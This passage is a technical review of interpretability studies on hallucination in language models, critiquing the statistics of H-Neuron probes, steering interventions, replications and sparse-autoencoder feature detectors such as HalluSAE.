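Finally, the researchers tested whether changing the selected neurons' activity changes the model's answers. They mainly intervened in the layer where detection was strongest and ran the same interventions on random neurons as a control:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Change in output, random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
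| Selected minus random | +0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

The selected neurons affect the output, but random ones have an effect of similar size. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so the selected neurons could still have a small advantage, but a large one is ruled out. The probability of a correct answer also stayed flat as the intervention got stronger.

Vankadaru and colleagues also tested each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset separately. They used McNemar's test, which compares two conditions using only the questions answered correctly under one and incorrectly under the other. With 16 tests, one would often be significant by chance, so they applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. None of the 16 comparisons was significant after the correction.

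Some of the combinations had little chance of passing. The tests used 20% of the data, which leaves about 18 wrong answers for Llama on the generated part of PubMedQA. To reach a p-value below 0.003, the exact version of McNemar's test needs at least ten questions on which the two conditions differ, even if all the differences go the same way. Steering would have had to correct more than half of these errors without causing any new ones. The same 20% share leaves fewer than 50 wrong answers in each of three other combinations.

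The researchers consider the null result most reliable on the datasets with more errors. These datasets give the tests more power, but they include exam questions on which Meditron and PMC-LLaMA were close to guessing. If a model does not know the answer, changing the activity of a few neurons cannot supply it, whatever those neurons do. If the researchers selected the neurons on pooled data, some may also just distinguish one dataset from another, and there is no reason to expect such neurons to control errors.

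BioMistral and Llama provide a fairer test on the exam questions, because both do much better than guessing and their test sets contain between about 220 and 1,170 wrong answers. Targeted steering had no significant advantage there either.

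## A five-step check applied to hallucination neurons

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for any claim that a small set of neurons carries a behaviour, and applied them to H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They concluded that the probes detect hallucinations, that removing the selected neurons changes the models' accuracy, and that these neurons are not unique. The evidence for detection is good, and the evidence against uniqueness is fairly good. The causal evidence is weak, because removing random neurons from the same layers changed accuracy by similar amounts.

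### The five checks and their thresholds

The researchers took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open and fitted a separate L1 probe for each dataset and model. Each probe used the CETT values of all 348,160 neurons as inputs. They counted any neuron with a non-zero weight as an H-Neuron, whereas Gao and colleagues counted only those with positive weights.

| Check | What the researchers compute | Result that casts doubt on localisation |
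|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Each selected neuron's strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unselected neuron | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 in size |
| Bootstrap overlap | Mean Jaccard similarity between at least five fits on resampled training data | Below 0.7 |
| L1 against L2 | Share of the L1 probe's neurons that also rank among the same number of top neurons in an L2 probe | Below 50% |
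| Intervention | Accuracy with the neurons scaled by 0, 1 and 2, and with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold, only a significance test |
| Overlap across datasets and models | Jaccard similarity between separately selected sets | At or near zero |

A bootstrap resample is a set of examples drawn with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size. It contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some more than once. For the last check, a hypergeometric test gives the probability that two random sets of neurons would overlap at least as much as the selected sets do.

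Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical guidelines and recommend that the field develop better ones. To do so, researchers could run the checks on artificial data in which a single neuron carries the whole signal, and again on data in which many neurons share it, to see how often each check gives the right answer.

### Did the replication exceed the original result?

The probes used between two and nine neurons and performed better than chance in all six combinations of model and dataset:

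| Model | Dataset | Neurons | AUROC | Gap from 0.5 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 0.474 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 0.128 | 0.629 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 0.235 | 0.658 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 0.455 | 0.885 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 0.112 | 0.532 |

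Cavus and colleagues state that their gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original gaps of 0.149 and 0.150. But the original gaps are differences in accuracy between the selected neurons and random ones, while the new gaps are AUROCs minus 0.5. The new definition would give a larger number even for an identical probe.

A second replication on Gemma 3 4B shows how much the gap depends on its definition. Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* describes this self-published project, which followed the original method closely and selected 38 neurons. The project's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports that the probe had an AUROC of 0.843 and an accuracy of 76.5% on 780 TriviaQA questions outside its training data. By the definition that Cavus and colleagues use, its gap is 0.343. Measured against the 62.0% accuracy that Gao and colleagues reported for random neurons, the gap is 0.145.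 The gap is therefore either more than double the original result or slightly below it.

Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It averages the share of hallucinated answers that a probe flags and the share of correct answers that it passes, so it equals ordinary accuracy when the two classes are the same size, as they were in the original tests. Gao and colleagues also trained only on TriviaQA, so the matching results are those for the replication's TriviaQA probe. Both columns are for Gemma 3 4B:

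| Test questions | Original probe | Replication's TriviaQA probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

On this measure, the replication does better only on BioASQ. It used nine neurons instead of about 35, which probably lowered its accuracy somewhat, but its test questions appear to have passed the same ten-reply filter as its training questions, which would make them easier to classify. In both studies, a few neurons could detect errors, but the replication's claim to have exceeded the original does not hold for TriviaQA.

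### Refusals, dropped questions and repeated runs

The scores also depend on the labelling rule, which puts refusals in the hallucinated class. Suppose refusals make up 30% of that class, and a probe separates them perfectly from correct answers but has an AUROC of 0.75 on real errors. Its overall AUROC would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.83. Reporting the share of refusals and a second AUROC without them would show how much they affect the score.

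Such a breakdown is especially useful for BioASQ because the scores there are very high. String matching may cause another problem on this dataset, because biomedical answers often have several names or long reference texts. If the judge marks most replies to one type of question as wrong, a probe can score well by detecting the question type.

In the second replication, the ten-reply filter removed 11% of the TriviaQA questions. The project's methods page, *Pipeline, evaluation, and the measurement contract*, reports that 3,115 of 3,500 passed. A detector in normal use would also have to handle the removed questions, and it would probably do worse on them.

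Two runs of what should be the same test on NQ-Open gave Gemma different AUROCs, 0.628 in the main results and 0.702 in the transfer experiment. Cavus and colleagues attribute such differences to variation in which neurons the L1 penalty selects, but sampling error alone could explain them. With 300 test questions split evenly between the classes, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 0.045. Gemma's lead over MedGemma on NQ-Open is only 0.016, which is too small to show that Gemma is better on that dataset.

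For a second TriviaQA run, Cavus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.820 with ten neurons and a gap of 0.404, which implies that they subtracted a reference value of 0.416 instead of 0.5. They may have used a baseline from random neurons, which the scoring function in hprobes, the same team's Python package, also reports according to its documentation. If so, their random neurons ranked answers worse than chance, and this gap is not comparable with the others in the paper.

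### Sample size and released code

Cavus and colleagues do not report how many questions remained after filtering. If the filter removed about as many as in the second replication, it would leave nearly 1,800 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

The replication that selected fewer neurons may have used a smaller training set. Both replications used C = 1.0, but one selected nine neurons on TriviaQA, while Nguyen's selected 38 with positive weights alone. In standard logistic regression software, C multiplies a sum over the training examples, so the same value of C restricts the probe more strongly when there are fewer examples. Nguyen trained on 2,000 questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A smaller training set in the other replication would explain at least part of the difference, although differences in labels or feature scaling could also cause it.

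The public package does not settle this, because its defaults differ from the settings in the paper:

| Setting | Paper | Package default |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons given to the probe | All 348,160 | The 5,000 whose values vary most |
| Penalty setting C | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Neurons counted as H-Neurons | Any non-zero weight | Positive weights only |
| Questions | Free-text answers | Multiple choice |

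The package details come from hprobes' *How It Works* and its listing in the Python Package Index. The package also puts all features on a common scale before fitting, a step that the paper does not mention. Someone who used the package unchanged would therefore be running a different experiment from the paper's. The paper refers readers to a separate repository, hprobes-protocol, for the study's own code and neuron lists.

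### Correlated partners

The first three checks all cast doubt on localisation in Gemma. The TriviaQA row comes from the second run, which selected ten neurons:

| Dataset | Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 | Bootstrap Jaccard similarity | L1 neurons also in the top L2 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

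Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 (86%) have a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Across all 22, the strongest correlation for each neuron ranges from 0.613 to 0.973.

Some of this could be chance, because the researchers compare each neuron with about 348,000 others and keep the highest value. For D unrelated neurons measured on n answers, the largest correlation is roughly

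$$|r|_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln D}{n}}$$

With 2,000 answers, this gives 0.11. With 50 answers, it gives 0.71, but the approximation is too high for samples this small. An exact calculation for normally distributed values gives about 0.61. Chance would typically produce a partner above 0.7 only with fewer than about 35 answers, so the correlations are probably real unless the filter removed nearly all the data. Extreme CETT values could still inflate the correlations, since one or two unusual answers can dominate them.

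The analysis lacks a comparison with ordinary neurons. All neurons in a layer share the same CETT denominator, so many unselected neurons may also have a partner above 0.7. If 86% of all neurons did, the selected ones would be typical, and almost any random set would exceed the 30% threshold. H-Neurons would still not be unique, but the result would describe CETT values in general rather than neurons related to hallucination. Cavus and colleagues could find the base rate by running the same calculation on several hundred random neurons.

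A correlated partner may not be a substitute either. Suppose a selected neuron correlates at 0.5 with the hallucination label and at 0.7 with its partner. The partner's correlation with the label could then be anywhere between −0.27 and 0.97, so it might carry no useful signal. For a partner with a correlation of 0.973, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.69. The closest pairs in the study must therefore share some of the signal, but pairs near the threshold may not.

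Researchers can test for substitutes by replacing each selected neuron with its closest partner, refitting the probe and comparing AUROCs on new questions. If the AUROC hardly falls, the partners work about as well as the selected neurons.

### Stability and the L2 ranking

The bootstrap results are less damaging than they first appear. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons, and at 0.69 they share about 82%. Random lists would share almost none. In the earlier simplified model, similarities of 0.45 to 0.69 correspond to only about 1.2 to 1.6 interchangeable neurons per signal.

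On BioASQ, all eight neurons have strongly correlated partners, yet the probe selects mostly the same neurons across bootstrap resamples. These neurons may predict errors somewhat better than their partners do. Or they may just have larger CETT values, which would make an L1 probe on unscaled features select them consistently. Repeating the bootstrap with scaled features would help distinguish these explanations.

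A threshold of 0.7 is also harder to meet with a short list. Two lists of four neurons that share three members have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6, so only identical lists pass. With eight neurons, two lists can differ by one member and still score 7/9, or 0.78. NQ-Open's result of 0.45 is therefore not clearly worse than TriviaQA's 0.47. With only five resamples, BioASQ's 0.69 is too close to the threshold to count as a pass or a failure.

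The L1 and L2 rankings disagree much more, on 75% to 100% of the selected neurons. We would expect this if an L1 probe keeps one neuron from a correlated group while an L2 probe divides the weight among all of them. But the rankings can also disagree when the L1 selection is perfectly stable. If the strongest signal comes from 20 near-identical neurons, they could fill all ten top places in the L2 ranking and exclude neurons that carry other signals. Low overlap is good evidence of redundancy somewhere in the model, but it does not show that each selected neuron has a substitute.

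In the documentation for their code, Gao and colleagues report that an L2 probe is typically 1% to 3% more accurate than an L1 probe, and they recommend L2 to anyone who only needs a detector. A few dozen neurons therefore provide most of the accuracy that a linear probe can get from the whole model. They can be sufficient in this sense even if other small sets would work equally well.

### Overlap across datasets and models

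No neuron appeared in the selections for all three datasets:

| Comparison | Shared neurons | Jaccard similarity | Hypergeometric p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ, Gemma | 4 | 0.286 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open, Gemma | 1 | 0.077 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open, Gemma | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ | 3 | 0.231 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The p-values assume that each probe was equally likely to choose any of the 348,160 neurons. But an L1 probe on unscaled data would mostly choose neurons whose CETT varies a lot. If both probes chose at random from the same 1,000 neurons, the probability of sharing four between TriviaQA and BioASQ would still be less than one in a million, while the probability of sharing at least one between TriviaQA and NQ-Open would be about 4%. The four neurons shared with BioASQ are therefore convincing evidence of a common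 signal, but the single neuron shared with NQ-Open is weak evidence.

The maximum possible Jaccard similarity also depends on the lengths of the lists. Even if all four NQ-Open neurons were among TriviaQA's ten, the similarity would be only 0.4. The 0.286 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is a substantial overlap, because even two resamples of TriviaQA reach only 0.47.

For the same reason, the lack of a neuron common to all three datasets is not strong evidence that each domain has its own neurons. NQ-Open's list has only four neurons and changes considerably between resamples. Two probes may also pick different neurons from the same correlated group, which would count as no overlap even though both probes rely on the same signal. Comparing groups instead of single neurons would avoid this problem.

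The two models share three neurons, in layers 16, 26 and 29. The neuron in layer 16 (number 4146) also appears in Gemma's selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ, and the one in layer 26 (number 3593) appears in its selections for TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues suggest both as targets for further experiments, but caution that they may only represent larger groups. Their comparison changes the dataset as well as the model. Because they selected neurons in both models on each of the three datasets, they could instead compare the lists for the same dataset, which would show more clearly what medical training changed.

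### Transfer without shared neurons

The probes transferred between datasets better than the overlap in neurons would suggest. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma, with training datasets in rows and test datasets in columns:

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | **0.811** | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | **0.969** | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | **0.702** |

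The six transfers range from 0.626 to 0.868 and average 0.726. Transfers in the six-domain study averaged only 0.563, but its tasks had different answer formats. Here all three datasets require free-text answers and use the same labelling rule, so the better transfer fits the view that format differences caused much of the earlier failure.

The NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two datasets' selections have no neurons in common. This is some of the study's best evidence that the selected neurons are not unique, because two separate sets can both predict the same errors. However, BioASQ is easy to score well on. Probes from both other datasets did better on it than on their own questions, which again raises the possibility of a simple cue such as refusals or question type.

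Transfer also depends on which dataset the probe was trained on. The BioASQ probe has the highest score on its own dataset and the lowest scores elsewhere, so it probably relies partly on features specific to BioASQ. On the other two datasets, it ranks answers better than chance, but its balanced accuracy at the original cut-off is 0.502 and 0.500, about the same as guessing. The NQ-Open probe has a similar problem on BioASQ, where its balanced accuracy is only 0.540 despite an AUROC of 0.809.

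### What happened when the neurons were removed

For the intervention check, Cavus and colleagues scaled the selected neurons and measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions, using five random seeds:

| Model and dataset | Removed (α = 0) | Unchanged (α = 1) | Doubled (α = 2) | Random neurons | p-value, removed against unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 | < 0.001 |
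| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.026 |

The researchers take this as confirmation that H-Neurons have a causal effect that random neurons from the same layers do not reproduce. In Gemma, removing nine H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and removing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Random neurons reproduced more than half of the effect, and the remaining 1.0 point equals five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, removing H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Because removing random neurons changed accuracy by twice as much, the 0.9-point drop is not clear evidence that the H-Neurons are special.

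The significance test does not address this, because it compares removal with no intervention. Disturbing almost any neurons that the model uses is likely to lower accuracy, because a disturbance can turn a right answer into any of many wrong ones but will rarely turn a wrong answer into the right one. The relevant test would compare removing H-Neurons with removing random neurons.

The p-values may also be too small. In a single run of 500 questions, a fall of 0.9 points is about five questions. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06 even if all five change in the same direction, so the reported 0.026 suggests that the researchers pooled the five seeds. But the seeds probably shared most of their questions, because the reported standard deviations in accuracy are 0.3 to 0.9 points, and separate samples of 500 would give about 2.2. Pooling would then count the same questions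 several times as if they were independent.

Gemma's 2.4-point fall is a net loss of 12 correct answers per 500. If 12 answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the p-value for one run would be 0.0005. If 26 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, it would be about 0.08. The table of averages would be the same in both cases, so the paper would need to report the number of changes in each direction.

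### The direction of the effect

If these neurons caused wrong answers, removing them should have raised accuracy, or at least not lowered it, and doubling them should have lowered it. In both models, both changes lowered accuracy, which is more like the effect of general disturbance.

The labelling rule complicates this reading because it counts refusals as incorrect. Gao and colleagues proposed that H-Neurons make a model too willing to answer. If so, a model without them might say "I don't know" more often. Accuracy would stay the same when a refusal replaced a wrong answer, but fall when it replaced a correct one. A useful reduction in hallucination could therefore appear as a small loss of accuracy. To test this, researchers would need separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

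The selection rule may also have contributed, because it included neurons with negative weights among the H-Neurons. Some of the nine may therefore have been more active on correct answers. Removing those could lower accuracy because they help produce correct answers, which is the opposite of the role being tested.

The original causal claim was about compliance with questionable prompts, so a fall in TriviaQA accuracy does not confirm it. The second replication tested compliance directly and included a control with random neurons. It used 1,000 FaithEval questions and a prompt that told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the passage contradicted that knowledge. According to the *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, compliance with the false passage rose by 2.09 percentage points for each unit of α when Nguyen scaled the 38 H-Neurons. With random sets of 38 neurons, it rose by 0.02 points,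 with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.16.

This is better evidence of a specific effect than the accuracy results are, although it comes from one model and an unreviewed project. The effect is also narrow. Tripling the neurons' activations raised compliance by 4.5 points compared with leaving them unchanged, and 862 of the 1,000 questions had the same outcome at every strength.

### Better comparison groups

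A stronger experiment would use many random sets and match them to the H-Neurons in CETT as well as in layer. With five random sets, the H-Neurons would have the largest effect by chance one time in six. Lowering that probability to one in 20 requires at least 19 sets.

The control that Cavus and colleagues propose for future work, with neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, would tell most if researchers removed the selected neurons, their partners and both together:

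| Explanation | Selected neurons removed | Partners removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the selected neurons matter | Large effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Each group can replace the other | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Both groups contribute separately | Moderate effect | Moderate effect | Large effect |
| Neither group causes the errors | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

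"Effect" here means the effect beyond that of a matched control set. Removing both groups could remove hundreds of neurons and damage the model, so the control for that condition should be correlated groups of the same size that do not predict hallucination.

How researchers remove a neuron can also matter. Setting its activation to zero removes both its average contribution, which later layers may depend on, and its variation between answers. Replacing the activation with its mean over many ordinary answers would remove only the variation, which a probe uses to tell right answers from wrong ones.

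### Testing one neuron at a time

The neurons in layers 16 and 26 are obvious candidates to remove separately, but accuracy would be a poor measure of the effect. If the nine H-Neurons contributed equally to Gemma's fall of 2.4 points, each would account for about 0.27 points. Even if removing one neuron changed only 1% of the answers, an experiment would need about 11,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.27-point drop. The change in the probability of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure because it can show a shift too small to alter the answer.

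The largest weight in a probe does not reliably show which neuron to test. In the second replication, neuron 4288 in layer 20 had a weight 1.65 times that of the next neuron, but the probe selected it at only three of nine penalty strengths. The project's overview, *Detection Is Not Enough*, reports that the neuron failed all six checks for a special role. Nguyen concludes that the L1 penalty had concentrated the weight of a group of correlated neurons on one of them.

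The two replications also allow an easy test of stability. Both used Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA and C = 1.0, so researchers could compare the 38 neurons from one with the nine or ten from the other. Agreement between separate teams would be stronger evidence than agreement between resamples of the same data, and a neuron on both lists would be a better candidate for removal.

### General ability and answer format

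Cavus and colleagues consider a test of general ability the most important follow-up to their intervention, and suggest MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. If removing H-Neurons lowered MMLU scores about as much as TriviaQA accuracy, it probably damaged the model's general ability. The researchers could also measure how well the altered model predicts ordinary text, which would detect damage that leaves most multiple-choice answers unchanged.

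A change in answer format can look like a change in knowledge or compliance. Nguyen used the standard FaithEval prompt, which asks for the exact answer text, but the automatic parser looked for an option letter. The parser failed on nine replies when the neurons were removed and on 150 when they were at triple strength. Matching the answer text recovered 140 of those 150 replies and raised the measured compliance rate from 63.6% to 72.1%. This 8.5-point correction is larger than the 4.5-point effect the project found with its other prompt.

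The string-matching judge in the study by Cavus and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that longer replies have more chances to include the reference answer. An intervention that shortened replies could therefore lower measured accuracy without changing the factual information stored in the model. Reporting average reply length at each value of α, and having people grade a sample of the answers that changed, would show whether this happened.

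## Sparse autoencoder features as an alternative to neurons

Some of the problems with hallucination neurons may come from using neurons as the unit of analysis. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and many neurons carry similar information. Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with learned features, each of which ideally responds to one thing. These features have given fairly clear results on a related question, whether a model recognises the person or film it is asked about. But probes trained on them have rarely outperformed probes trained on ordinary hidden states, and retraining the autoencoder can change many of the features.

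### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values z, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

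The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, called its direction, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of directions. If only features 7 and 90 are active, with values 5 and 2, the result is five times the first direction plus twice the second, plus the constant b_dec. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\, S(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(z) measures how active the features are, for example by adding up their values. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

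The features might be less entangled than neurons because there are far more of them. The hidden state of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, while one commonly used autoencoder for it has 131,072 features. Only about 30 of these are active at a typical token, so unrelated topics that have to share neurons could have separate features. However, the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the hidden state accurately from few active features, so a feature need not match a human concept or a quantity that the model uses.

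### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

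They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each entity's name. A feature's separation score for unknown entities is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each f is the share of entities of that kind on which the feature is active. A feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. The researchers computed the score separately for the four types of entity and ranked features by their lowest score, so a feature that worked only for songs would rank low. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

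As a further test, they used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table gives the share of songs on which each feature was active:

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the "unknown" feature missed nearly half the songs in both Gemma models. Some titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts.

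The features might instead respond to how predictable a word is. Ferrando and colleagues reject this explanation because the features' activations had a correlation of at most 0.067 with token probability. But when a feature is rarely active, token probability can differ substantially between its active and inactive tokens even if the correlation is low. The highest correlation was for the "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B, which is active on 0.6% of tokens. If we treat this feature as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that token probability is about 0.9 standard deviations higher when it is on. Predictability could therefore explain part of the feature's behaviour. The "unknown" feature in the same model had a correlation of almost exactly zero.

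### Steering refusals and fabricated answers

To test for a causal effect, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the hidden state while the instruction-tuned model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced them. For instance, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented athlete, but made up an answer when the "known" direction was added. Refusals fell much further when the model's weights were changed so that no component could add to the hidden state along the "unknown" direction.

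The study compared these effects with those of ten random features at the same strength, which gives better causal evidence than a comparison with no intervention. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction did not reduce refusals. The added vector was also about twice as long as the hidden state, which puts the model in a state it would rarely reach on its own.

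These features can affect hallucination by changing whether the model attempts an answer, because a model that refuses fewer questions about unknown entities usually fabricates more answers. Gao and colleagues proposed a similar effect for H-Neurons. This effect does not show whether any feature controls the accuracy of the answers a model does give.

The feature with the best separation score did not always have the clearest effect. Some attention heads in later layers move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. Steering with an "unknown" feature can reduce the attention these heads give to the name. In Gemma 2 9B, the top-ranked "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten tests, while the second-ranked feature did so in nine. A researcher who kept only the top feature would have concluded that there was no effect.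 Ranking features by how well they predict a label therefore has the same weakness as ranking neurons that way.

A separate experiment came closer to ordinary hallucination detection. The researchers excluded refusals and looked for features that activated differently just before right answers than just before wrong ones. The best single feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on news text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature therefore plausibly represents something like "information is missing", an interpretation that probe weights on neurons do not provide.

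Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also built a dataset of invented facts about unknown entities. They used sparse projections to extract directions linked to confabulation, and report that steering along these directions changes the model's behaviour with little disruption. Both studies focus on cases where the model has little to recall. Cheang and colleagues found that detectors do much worse on false answers about familiar subjects, where a feature that marks unfamiliar names would be of little use.

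### HalluSAE: attribution followed by an L1 probe

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a full detector from autoencoder features. They used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders, a public collection that covers every layer of the model. The method has three stages:

1. For each layer, measure the squared distance between an answer's feature values and the average for correct answers. Keep the range of layers over which hallucinated answers move away from this average, here layers 23 to 35.
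2. Give each feature in those layers an attribution score and keep the top 100.
3. Train an L1-penalised logistic regression on these 100 features, choosing the penalty by fivefold cross-validation.

The attribution score for feature i is

$$C_i = z_i\; d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

where z_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its direction, and the two u vectors are those that the model uses to compute the logits of the wrong and correct answer tokens. If the activation is 6 and the direction's dot products with the two vectors are 0.10 and −0.05, the score is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. Leaving out the final normalisation, the feature directly raises the wrong token's logit by 0.9 relative to the correct one.

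This score is more clearly connected to the output than a probe weight is, but it ignores the feature's effects through later layers. Chen and colleagues describe the selected features as causes of hallucination, but they report no experiment that changes the features and measures the answers.

The detector was trained on HaluEval, from which the researchers took 900 hallucinated and 900 correct answers. GPT-4o labelled the answers and human experts reviewed the labels. A second test used 4,000 TriviaQA answers, half of them hallucinated, without retraining. The table gives AUROCs for HalluSAE and three of its eight baselines:

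| Method | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from ten sampled replies | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| SAPLMA, a linear probe on layer 35 | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope, a small neural network on six layers | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |

The lead over the best baseline is 0.085 on HaluEval but only 0.015 on TriviaQA, so part of the HaluEval lead may depend on cues specific to that dataset. The paper presents one feature as evidence of a systematic type of error because the examples that activate it most strongly all wrongly give the year 1993. But a feature that responds to "1993" would predict errors on any dataset where that year is a common wrong answer, without carrying any information about falsehood.

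### Random features and stability in HalluSAE

Chen and colleagues include a control with random features from the same layers, but report different results for it in different places. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Comparison | HalluSAE features | Random features | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Contribution of each stage | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Appendix, average of ten random sets | 0.840 | 0.623 | 0.217 |

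The selected features do better every time, so selection probably helps, but the size of the advantage is unclear. The full method's AUROC also differs between the appendix (0.840) and the main results (0.804).

Random features are also a weaker baseline than random neurons. A random neuron has some activation on nearly every answer. With about 30 of 131,072 features active at a token, a set of 100 features drawn at random would have none active about 98% of the time, so a probe using one token could barely beat chance. The reported scores are well above that, so the random features were probably more active than average. For the appendix, the researchers required a mean activation of at least 5.0, but this makes the comparison fair only if the mean includes the answers on which a feature is inactive. Matching random features to the selected ones by how often they are active would resolve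 this problem.

The stability tests cover the choice of layers but not of features. Over 1,000 resamples of the data, the selected range of layers had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.925 with the original range. Reselecting a similar range of layers is much easier than reselecting the same 100 features from 13 layers with 131,072 features each. The paper does not report how many of the 100 would return on resampled data, or how many keep a non-zero weight in the L1 probe. Chen and colleagues standardised the features before fitting, which avoids the L1 penalty's bias towards features with large values, but correlated features can still replace one another.

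### Comparison with strong dense probes

In a much larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features improve probes in general. They assembled 113 classification datasets, covering tasks from grammar to whether the answer to a science question is correct. Their main experiments also used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope.

Each SAE probe was an L1-penalised logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five methods applied directly to the hidden state: L2-penalised logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

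The researchers evaluated a toolkit of probing methods instead of picking the best SAE probe after the fact. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. If the SAE probes were useful, the second toolkit should have a higher average test AUROC.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which interpretable features might help more. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions.

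Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. An easily named feature can therefore be narrower than its name suggests, which is a serious concern for hallucination detectors that already transfer poorly.

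A weak baseline could have made SAE probes look more useful than they were. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat baseline probes on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value over the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that could also combine information from every token.

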